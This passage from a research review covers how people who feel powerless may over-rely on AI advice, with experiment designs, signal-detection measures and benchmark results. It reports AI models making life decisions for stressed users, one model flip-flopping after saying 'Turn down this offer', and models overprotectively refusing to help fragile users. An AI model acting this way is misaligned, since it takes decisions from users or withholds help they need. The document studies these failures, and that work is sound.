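*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides a template. The study simulated an AI assistant that stated a confidence between 50% and 95% for each answer and was right with that probability. Over 30 science questions with two options each, the assistant was right 71% of the time and participants on their own 67%. If their errors are unrelated, a participant and the assistant should disagree on about 13 of the 30 questions, with the assistant right on about seven of those and wrong on about six.

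The method can detect changes in how people use advice. Doctors doing a similar task with diagnoses accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong ones when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. But Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the correct answer after each question. The proposed experiment should leave out this feedback, since it would teach people how good the advisor is and might restore their sense of control.

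Participants should answer each question once before they see the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that showing advice alongside the question gives people less reason to engage with it and can artificially inflate over-reliance. That study offered a bonus for correct answers both before and after the advice. Paying for correct first answers matters here because people who have just learned that effort is pointless may otherwise guess carelessly, then switch to the advised answer because they had no view of their own.

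Researchers would tell half of each group that the advice comes from an AI and the other half that it comes from a person. Everyone should read the same prewritten text, so that wording can't explain a difference between the two halves. They should also all hear that the advisor got about seven in ten earlier questions right. When Cheng and colleagues compared an AI with a supposed human, they delayed the messages to make the human more believable. They also asked participants at the end whether they had believed the human was real, and analyzed the results with and without those who doubted it.

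### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

Signal-detection theory assumes that every piece of advice seems convincing to some degree, that right advice seems more convincing on average, and that people accept whatever exceeds their threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's. H is the share of right advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept:

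d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. The threshold, c, is positive if they tend to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it.

Suppose the high-control group accepts 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Its sensitivity is

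d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78

The low-control group accepts 45% of wrong advice, so it over-relies more. What this means depends on how it treats right advice:

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High control | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Low control, lower threshold | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 | 67% |
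| Low control, poorer discrimination | 60% | 45% | 0.38 | −0.06 | 58% |

In the second row, people accept more advice, both right and wrong, but tell the two apart as well as before. In the third row, only wrong advice has become more convincing. This also changes c, because c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between right and wrong advice, and that midpoint has moved. Researchers who looked only at c would mistake part of the change for greater willingness to accept advice.

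The last column assumes the AI is right in 62% of disagreements, roughly the share in the data Berger and colleagues analyzed. The group with the lower threshold is more accurate than the high-control group, despite following more wrong advice. If the AI were right in less than half of disagreements, the lower-threshold group would be less accurate.

The two patterns also fit different explanations. The external-agent and low-confidence explanations predict a lower threshold. A preference for neat explanations should reduce discrimination if the wrong answers are the neater ones. The researchers could arrange this by giving some wrong answers a single tidy reason and some right answers a messier one.

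Most people seem to start with a high threshold for accepting an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Their final answers would have been correct in roughly 52% of these disagreements, compared with 62% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. In tasks like these, people would probably become more accurate if feeling powerless lowered their threshold.

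*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) provides weak evidence of this pattern. Participants who felt less autonomy while using an AI were slightly more accurate and also over-relied on it slightly more (r = −0.15 between autonomy and each outcome). We would expect this if they accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, and the AI was usually right. But following the AI may have made them feel less autonomous, rather than the reverse.

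### Other measures of reliance

Many published measures can't distinguish a lower threshold from poorer discrimination. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance. Over-reliance is identical in the two low-control rows above. Accuracy differs, but it depends on how often the AI is right. Eight studies reported the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. If only disagreements are counted, it would rise from 49% in the high-control group to 64% with the lower threshold and 54% with poorer discrimination.

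Ten of the studies used a more informative pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. With two-option questions, relative AI reliance equals H, and relative self-reliance equals 1 − F. Researchers can therefore calculate d′ and c from results that many studies already report.

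The calculation fails if a participant accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of opportunities, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did for judgments of whether a teammate was an AI. A participant who accepted all six wrong answers would then get a rate of 6.5/7, or 93%, instead of 100%. With only six cases, the correction is large, so a statistical model that estimates all participants together would be better.

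Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise or interests. A crowd worker answering science questions for ten cents each has much less reason to welcome an authority than someone facing eviction. The claims game can lower perceived control for a few minutes, but it can't make the stakes as high as they are in an eviction.

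### How many participants

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a comparison of two groups needs about

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size, which is unrelated to d′. The corrected estimate for earlier control threats was d = 0.38. Detecting an effect of that size would require about 110 people in each group (16/0.144), or 220 in all. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, so 220 is realistic.

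Showing that the effect is specific to AI takes many more participants. The low-control and high-control groups have to differ more when the advice comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. This compares two differences, each with its own random error, so each group must be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two. The total is therefore four times as large, about 875, assuming that low control has no effect on how much participants defer to advice from people. If that effect is half as large as the effect for AI advice, the difference to detect falls to 0.19 and the study needs about 3,500 participants.

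A study that found an effect but tested only AI advice could not rule out that powerless people listen more to everyone. A study of 220 people that found a significant effect for AI advice but not for human advice would not rule this out either, because the two effects could still be nearly the same size.

Including a neutral group means the study needs more participants. If half of a difference of 0.38 between the low-control and high-control groups came from the high-control group feeling unusually capable, the low-control and neutral groups would differ by only 0.19. Detecting that takes about 440 people per group.

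Asking each person more questions would reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose people's true rates of accepting wrong advice average 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each person saw only six pieces of wrong advice, chance would add so much variation to the observed rates that researchers would need nearly twice as many participants as if they knew the true rates. With 20 pieces each, they would need about a quarter more.

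People who already depend on chatbots may respond differently, so researchers should measure dependence beforehand. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) distinguishes instrumental dependence, needing a chatbot for tasks one could once do alone, from relational dependence, a tendency to prioritize interacting with one.

### Questions with no right answer

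Science questions are convenient for studies, but the woman who lost her flat faces a different kind of question, whether to choose a deposit or emergency housing. Park and colleagues studied choices like hers without having to decide which option was correct. Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read dilemmas in which two of those values conflicted, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers wrote replies that varied the recommended option separately from the reason given for it. For example, one reply recommended the promotion because the extra money would help the person care for the children.

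In the proposed experiment, advice against the value that a participant ranks higher could stand in for wrong advice. The dilemmas and replies would take work to prepare. Park and colleagues started with 200 dilemmas, of which only 18 passed their checks, and they used eight. They also had 42 people confirm that it was clear what each reply recommended and which value it appealed to.

But a person can have good reasons to act against the value that scored higher. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, 40% picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, making it the most common choice. Many people evidently want an advisor that challenges them, and taking such advice may be a considered change of mind rather than deference. A second interview a week later would help distinguish the two. If low-control participants returned to their first choice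 more often than others once the feeling of low control had passed, they had probably deferred.

Researchers could also let participants chat freely about a decision of their own and count how often they ask for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues built an AI grader that sorts requests this way. On a test set of 219 messages, it agreed with each of two human experts at a level above 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.67). Random assignment should make habits of phrasing equally common in every group, so a higher rate in the low-control group would suggest that low control makes people ask for more verdicts, whether or not they follow them.

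### Matched prompts for AI models

Over-reliance also depends on what the AI does. If models take over more decisions when users sound powerless, those users will end up deferring more even if they are no more inclined to defer than other users. To test this, researchers need pairs of prompts that differ only in how powerless the user sounds.

In each version, the woman asks whether to pay the deposit or wait for emergency housing, and gives the same sums, dates and options. One version adds that nothing she tries makes any difference and that she no longer feels able to decide. A second adds an equally long but neutral detail about the flat. A third adds that she is sad to leave her old neighborhood, to separate the effect of powerlessness from that of distress.

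The experiment should vary her access to other help independently of how powerless she feels. A direct recommendation is more reasonable if she can't afford a lawyer and the landlord wants an answer tonight than if she has a month and a free advice center nearby. A model that recommends more firmly in the first case may be responding sensibly to her situation. It would be a problem if the model recommended more firmly because she felt powerless, when her options were the same.

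Graders would then score three things separately:

- whether the reply makes the decision for her;
- whether it expresses more certainty than the facts support;
- whether it helps her judge, for example by explaining what she would lose under each option or asking about something that could change the answer.

A reply can do all three. It might tell her to pay the deposit, call this certainly right, and still explain the risks well.

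The facts should also vary, from cases where the deposit is plainly a mistake to cases where the choice is close. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies signal detection to language models deciding when to act. It plots how often a model answers yes against the strength of the evidence. The slope of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where the model switches from mostly no to mostly yes corresponds to c. A lower switching point for powerless users would mean that the model gives them a firm recommendation on weaker evidence. A flatter slope would be worse, because the model's recommendations to them would depend less on the facts.

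### What existing tests measure

Existing tests cover parts of this, but none of those below compares powerless users with otherwise identical ones:

| Test | What it scores | Comparison built in | Main problem here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severity of distorted beliefs, values and actions in real conversations | None | A user's hardship can raise the score |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a reply supplies the verdict itself | None between users in different circumstances | Sound and unsound verdicts count the same |
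| HumanAgencyBench | Six behaviors that support users' agency | None | Every test of an important decision includes a plea |
| ImpactBench | 809 behaviors in simulated conversations | Teenagers and adults | Simulated users often apply strong pressure |

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the right question. One of the six behaviors it tests, "Defer Important Decisions," means leaving the decision to the user, so a high score means the AI did not take over. In each of 500 tests, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. The model starts with ten points and loses some for each fault an AI grader finds.

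In early trials, models consistently left such decisions to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added a reason for the model to decide, such as the user's stress, to every test. The 25 models they evaluated then averaged only 39.2%, with developers ranging from 17.8% for xAI to 59.5% for Anthropic. A typical reply hesitated and then recommended a course of action anyway. This suggests that the added reasons change what models do, but nobody can tell by how much, or whether stress matters more than other reasons, without scores on the same tests with the reasons removed. Running those tests would be a simple first experiment, and would also update the results, since the models date from 2025 or earlier.

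*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in conversations of up to six turns. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behavior in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the undesired behavior in 43.9%. In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a secure job against an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave the user a framework for comparing the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned this, it went back to discussing trade-offs. A grader who saw only the last reply would have missed that the model had told the user what to do.

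The benchmark would be easy to adapt. Each scenario has a teenage and an adult version with the same goal, and a researcher could write powerless and neutral versions instead. The comparison by age found differences, such as models being 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps for teenagers to try on their own. But each behavior was measured in only 30 conversations per age group, and with hundreds of behaviors, some large gaps will appear by chance. A study of powerlessness should choose a few behaviors in advance and test each with several hundred pairs.

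A study should also avoid measuring behaviors that models always or never show. All ten models failed every test of avoiding harmful intrusion into users' planning, so those tests can't show whether powerless users fare worse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that these criteria need further checking.

Scoring only whether the AI leaves decisions to the user would reward models that withhold help. A model that refuses to discuss the deposit because the woman sounds fragile would score well without helping her decide. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) lists both overprotection and dependence on reassurance among the failures in its benchmark.

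### Simulated users and automated graders

Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users, but the simulation can create the effect under study. An AI told to play a powerless person may beg for an answer more often than one told to play a neutral person, and the model under test may just be responding to the begging. In ImpactBench, experts judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. They found the user at least somewhat realistic in 81%, but this doesn't show that real people in trouble behave this way.

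It is safest to start with a single fixed message, so that the request is identical in both versions. Later tests can use longer conversations in which the user makes the same demands at the same points. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did this by giving the simulated user goals for particular turns, such as mentioning a deadline in the third turn. Repeated runs of a scenario differed in what they covered 6.1% of the time with these goals and 18.9% of the time without them. People who don't know which version they are reading should then rate how hard the user pushed.

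Automated graders need the same blinding, because a user's crisis can raise the severity rating by itself, as it could in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The grader should see every reply next to the neutral version of the prompt. Replies that mention the user's feelings would still reveal the condition, so researchers would have to edit out those phrases or check whether they change the scores.

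Random grading errors make a real effect look smaller. In ImpactBench, the grader matched the majority of human experts in 83% of cases. If a grader misjudges one reply in six regardless of the prompt, a true difference of 6 percentage points will appear as 4. Errors that are more common for one version of the prompt are a more serious problem, because they can produce a difference where none exists.

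Human graders are also an imperfect standard. For the four ImpactBench behaviors that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed in 44% to 73% of cases. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowd workers assess 900 replies and found that their AI grader agreed with the average human score better than individual workers did (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). But an average can hide disagreement about values. Some people think a good adviser should tell a desperate person what to do, and their ratings will count as errors if a grader is trained to match a majority who disagree. Researchers could report results separately for graders who hold each view and check whether the difference between powerless and neutral users appears in both groups.

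A reliable difference in models' replies might not affect people. Researchers could test this by using those replies as the advice in the human experiment. Participants with low and high perceived control would each receive a reply written for either a powerless user or a neutral user, with the same facts and recommendation. If the replies written for powerless users led both groups to accept more wrong advice, the model's behavior would be enough to cause over-reliance. If only the low-control group accepted more, the over-reliance would depend on both how people feel and how the model responds to it.

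## Interface and model design that could reduce over-reliance

Which design would help people who feel powerless depends on why they defer. Making the woman who lost her flat wait ten seconds before she accepts a chatbot's advice might help if she is too discouraged to check it. It won't help much if she has nobody else to ask. Designers can choose among several measures, which address different reasons for deferring:

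| Measure | What the user sees | Reason for deferring that it might address |
|---|---|---|
| Forced thinking | A request to answer first, wait or give a reason | Too little confidence or hope to check the advice |
| Explanations adapted to trust | Reasons for or against the advice, depending on the user's trust | Faith in the AI's authority |
| Declining to advise | "No advice available" on some questions | A belief that the AI can make sense of everything |
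| Questions about goals | Questions about what matters to the user | A wish to hand over value judgments |
| Adjustable advice | Settings that change the recommendation | A lack of control over the AI |
| Outside help | A human check, or a person to contact | Dependence on the AI as the only adviser |

Researchers have tested versions of most of these measures, but apparently they have never selected participants who feel little control over their lives or lowered participants' sense of control. Any claim about how well the measures would work for such people is therefore an inference.

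### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some designs showed a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI had picked out the wrong ingredient, the results were as follows:

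| Design | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. Over all the questions, people did about as well with the forcing designs as with the others, presumably because they lost some of what they gained by rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions when they also rejected some of its right ones.

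People who liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design prevents over-reliance. Users' high approval of disempowering conversations with Claude also suggests this.

The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in this group and from 50% to 37% among the others, where the drop was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a difference, because both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 percentage points). But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Feeling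 powerless is different from disliking mental effort, but people who think nothing they do matters may put just as little effort into a compulsory first answer.

Asking people for their own judgment first can even increase over-reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI gave wrong predictions for four of the students. Participants who had to decide before seeing the AI's prediction had about 1.6 times the odds of ending up agreeing with a wrong prediction, compared with those who didn't.

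The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Some may instead have made the same mistake as the AI and stopped thinking because it agreed with them. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so one or two unusual students could also have produced the result. Whatever the reason, answering first protects people only if they still give their own answer some weight when the AI disagrees, and people who doubt themselves may not.

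Requiring students to write a reason for each decision reduced their acceptance of flawed AI suggestions. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students at a US university received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just written. Four were sound and four were flawed, such as one that cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall; it was 81% without the justification requirement and 86% with it.

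Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, while the threshold for accepting a suggestion (c) moved only from −0.63 to −0.43. The students had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as slightly more reluctant to accept any. Yet many of their reasons were as brief as "worth adding", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. The requirement may have worked partly by slowing them down. Excluding those who accepted everything, students took a median of about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they did not.

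These students were judging changes to their own work in a subject they were studying. The woman may know nothing about the rules on deposits, and the most honest reason she could give might be that the chatbot is more likely to be right than she is, which is sometimes a good reason.

The wording of a prompt also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People over-relied less when a prompt asked them to identify the plan's assumptions than when it asked what would happen if a step changed. But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt, and after adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. In *Engaging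 with AI* (2025), questions from an AI encouraged reflection but may have made people's decisions worse. Designers can't assume that a prompt to think will help.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite Swaroop and colleagues, who identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort and felt less agency and choice when using AI decision support. Of all this research, this finding comes closest to linking over-reliance with powerlessness. However, the over-reliers' lower sense of agency concerned their use of the AI, and letting the AI decide may have caused it.

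### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

An AI system could correct for too much or too little trust by changing the explanations it gives. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this by asking people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every question. When trust was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. When trust was below 5, adding reasons that supported the answer reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13–31%.

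Timing mattered, since giving reasons for doubt with every answer helped less. When the assistant was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with these constant reasons than with none, perhaps because they had learned to ignore a warning that always appeared. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" did not help them. Each condition had only 20 to 30 people, and everyone learned the correct answer after each question, which chatbot users rarely do.

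This approach could go wrong for people who rely on an AI without trusting it. Suppose the woman rates her trust in the chatbot at 3 but plans to follow its advice because she can't afford a lawyer. The system would treat her rating as a sign that she might reject good advice, and give her more reasons to pay the deposit. If the advice is wrong, those reasons would weaken the doubts that might have protected her. Adapting explanations to the AI's uncertainty, or to how much the user could lose, would avoid this problem.

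### An AI that declines to advise

An AI that sometimes declines to advise might seem less like an authority with an answer for everything. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's use of the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions. For some of them, the AI offered no advice on two of the middle four decisions, having told them that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions:

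| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. The researchers attribute the rise in acceptance to this lower effort, but estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

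This experiment doesn't show whether declining prevents over-reliance, because the AI's advice was always right. The AI also declined at random, whereas a real system would ideally decline when it was likely to be wrong. The participants who doubted their financial knowledge are the closest match for users who feel powerless, though a loose one. They accepted far more advice in both conditions, which was the right choice here because the advice was correct.

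Declining to advise also harms some people more than others. Suppose that a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about whether to pay a deposit. A tenant whose lawyer would be right 85% of the time is better off if the chatbot refers him to the lawyer. A tenant who has only her own judgment, and would be right half the time, is 10 percentage points less likely to be right if the chatbot declines. A chatbot that declined whenever it was less than 70% sure would therefore harm the person with the fewest alternatives. She would be better off if it gave its best answer and said how uncertain it was, provided that she understood the warning.

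### Asking what the user wants

Asking users about their goals could stop them from handing over their value judgments. Before discussing the deposit, the chatbot might ask the woman how much she cares about staying near her sister or keeping some savings. But such questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 people in everyday scenarios such as finding an apartment in Chicago. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation, and the rest received one straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the scenario.

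People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error on a topic that one of the questions had covered. For example, a chatbot might ask the woman how she wants to view flats, then suggest one that offers the kind of viewing she prefers but overlook that she is free only on Sundays. Because they had just discussed viewings, she might assume that the chatbot had got that part right.

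The recommendations also took participants' answers into account, which gave participants a good reason to be more accepting. The experiment can't separate this effect of a more personal answer from the effect of being asked questions. Participants were also checking requirements the researchers had invented, and people may be more careful about their own rent. Still, someone who has received only form letters for weeks could be especially pleased to feel understood and reluctant to look for mistakes.

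An interface could reduce over-reliance by showing each of the user's requirements beside the part of the answer that is supposed to meet it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A short checklist could make checking that easy, but an AI that has overlooked a requirement may also mark it as met.

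Once it has answers to its questions, a model could tell the woman that paying the deposit makes sense if a home of her own matters most to her, and that waiting makes sense if she needs her savings for something else. That would leave the value judgment to her, but not every question involves one. If the supposed landlord doesn't own the flat, the model should tell her so and advise her not to pay, rather than present the decision as a choice between priorities.

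### When a feeling of control increases reliance

Letting people adjust an AI's recommendations seems likely to make them feel less powerless, especially as people dislike AI systems that act without asking. But in three experiments reported in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023), users given this control complied more with the system's recommendations, trusted it more and felt that they understood it better. Explanations were less dependable because they made the task more complex and helped only some users, depending on how well they could handle complex tasks.

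More compliance is an improvement only if the advice is good. Adjustable advice can also increase compliance just because people start from the AI's answer. Suppose the woman guesses that her application for housing aid will take 40 days, and the chatbot estimates 60. If she could choose any number, she might settle on 45, which is a weight of advice of 0.25. If the interface only lets her move the chatbot's estimate by up to five days, the lowest she can go is 55, a weight of 0.75. She may well feel more in control, even though she can no longer choose 45.

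In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of control. They had 181 people rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job, see a recommendation and then revise their ratings. Every participant made the final assessment, but the groups differed in what they could do or what the researchers told them about the recommendation:

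| Kind of control | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| No additional control | 0.06 |
| Participants set the AI's priorities | 0.30 |
| A colleague used the AI to produce the recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendation | 0.33 |

The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the settings had no effect on them, and the colleague didn't exist. If people gave the advice more weight, they did so because of what they believed about it.

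The evidence that they did is not very strong. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant (p = .011, with a cut-off of .0125). The published test statistics also imply 187 participants instead of 181, and a result so close to the cut-off could depend on those six people. The weight of 0.06 is very low compared with the 0.41 in the pension experiment, so the first group may have been unusually dismissive of the advice. The applicants also had no objectively correct ratings, so nobody can say whether following the advice more closely was a mistake.

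Even so, the two studies together suggest that a feeling of control can increase reliance without improving judgment. This is especially dangerous for people who feel powerless, if control is what they miss most. A company could give them sliders that make them feel better and more willing to follow its product's advice, without improving their decisions. Telling them that a human has checked the advice carries the same danger if the check was cursory or never happened.

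### Real control

Users have real control if their actions can change the outcome. Settings should alter the recommendation, an appeal should have a reasonable chance of succeeding, and a human adviser should be available before the decision is due. A housing office that uses AI to rank applicants could publish how many people appeal, how many succeed and how long they wait, because without these figures an appeal button may reassure applicants even if it helps none of them.

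For the woman, real control would mostly mean having more options. The chatbot could tell her whether, and until when, she can get the deposit back, and give her the number of a free housing adviser who is available before the landlord's deadline. If she overrates the chatbot because she depends on it, having someone else to ask should make her judge its advice more critically. None of these trials offered people a real alternative source of help, so they did not test this.

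Researchers could separate real control from the feeling of control by giving one group working settings, a second group settings that do nothing, and a third group no settings. Everyone would then see both right and wrong AI advice. People who use the working settings well should accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. If people whose settings do nothing accept more of both than people with no settings, the feeling of control is causing over-reliance.

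### Who bears the cost of friction

Extra steps cost more for people who have little time. Three more minutes is a small price for a student in class, but not for someone using a phone between shifts or writing in a second language. Some people will give up on the chatbot and decide without it. Suppose that people who simply follow a chatbot make the right choice 80% of the time, while those who decide alone do so 50% of the time. A compulsory written reason raises the success rate to 85% among those who continue, but one in five people gives up. The overall rate is then

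0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%

Decisions have become slightly worse on average, and the people who gave up have lost 30 percentage points. These people probably have the least time and support. If a trial's analysis included only the people who finished, the measure would appear to have worked.

Designers can limit the burden of extra steps by reserving them for decisions that are expensive and hard to reverse. Asking for a reason before the woman transfers her savings is easier to justify than asking every time she accepts a change to an email. She could also catch many of the errors that matter quickly if she had the right information in front of her, such as the deadline on the housing office's website.

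### Whether a system should infer that a user feels powerless

If a system applied these measures only to people who seemed to feel powerless, it would often choose the wrong people. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict people's trust from how they had used the assistant, but the predictions weren't accurate enough to identify moments of high or low trust. Perceived control over life would probably be harder to infer, since it may not affect how a person answers any particular question.

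Even a fairly accurate detector of powerlessness would wrongly flag many users. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users feel powerless, and that the system identifies 80 of them but also flags 15% of the other 900, or 135 people. Of the 215 people flagged, 63% would not feel powerless. They would face unnecessary questions and delays, which might lead some of them to doubt their own judgment.

Correct guesses raise problems too. A record of who feels powerless would be valuable to anyone selling loans or looking for tenants who won't complain. The woman might never know that the record existed or that it changed the chatbot's answers. Secretly adjusting answers to a person's supposed state of mind takes away some of the control that the measure is meant to protect, even if the intention is kind.

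The system can ask a user about facts that bear on good advice, such as how soon she has to decide, whether she has someone to ask and what losses she could bear. It rarely needs to know how she feels. If she says that nothing she does makes any difference, the system can respond to that without storing it or assigning her to a category.

Users could also choose how much a chatbot should question them. People often misjudge how they use AI, as the chat donors studied by Cheng and colleagues did. A monthly summary of the decisions a user had asked a chatbot to make could help correct this without anyone inferring the user's state of mind, as long as only the user could see it. Some people would still choose to be told what to do, some of them because they felt powerless. A chatbot could respect that choice for everyday questions but still ask users, whatever their settings, to confirm any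 payment they could not get back.
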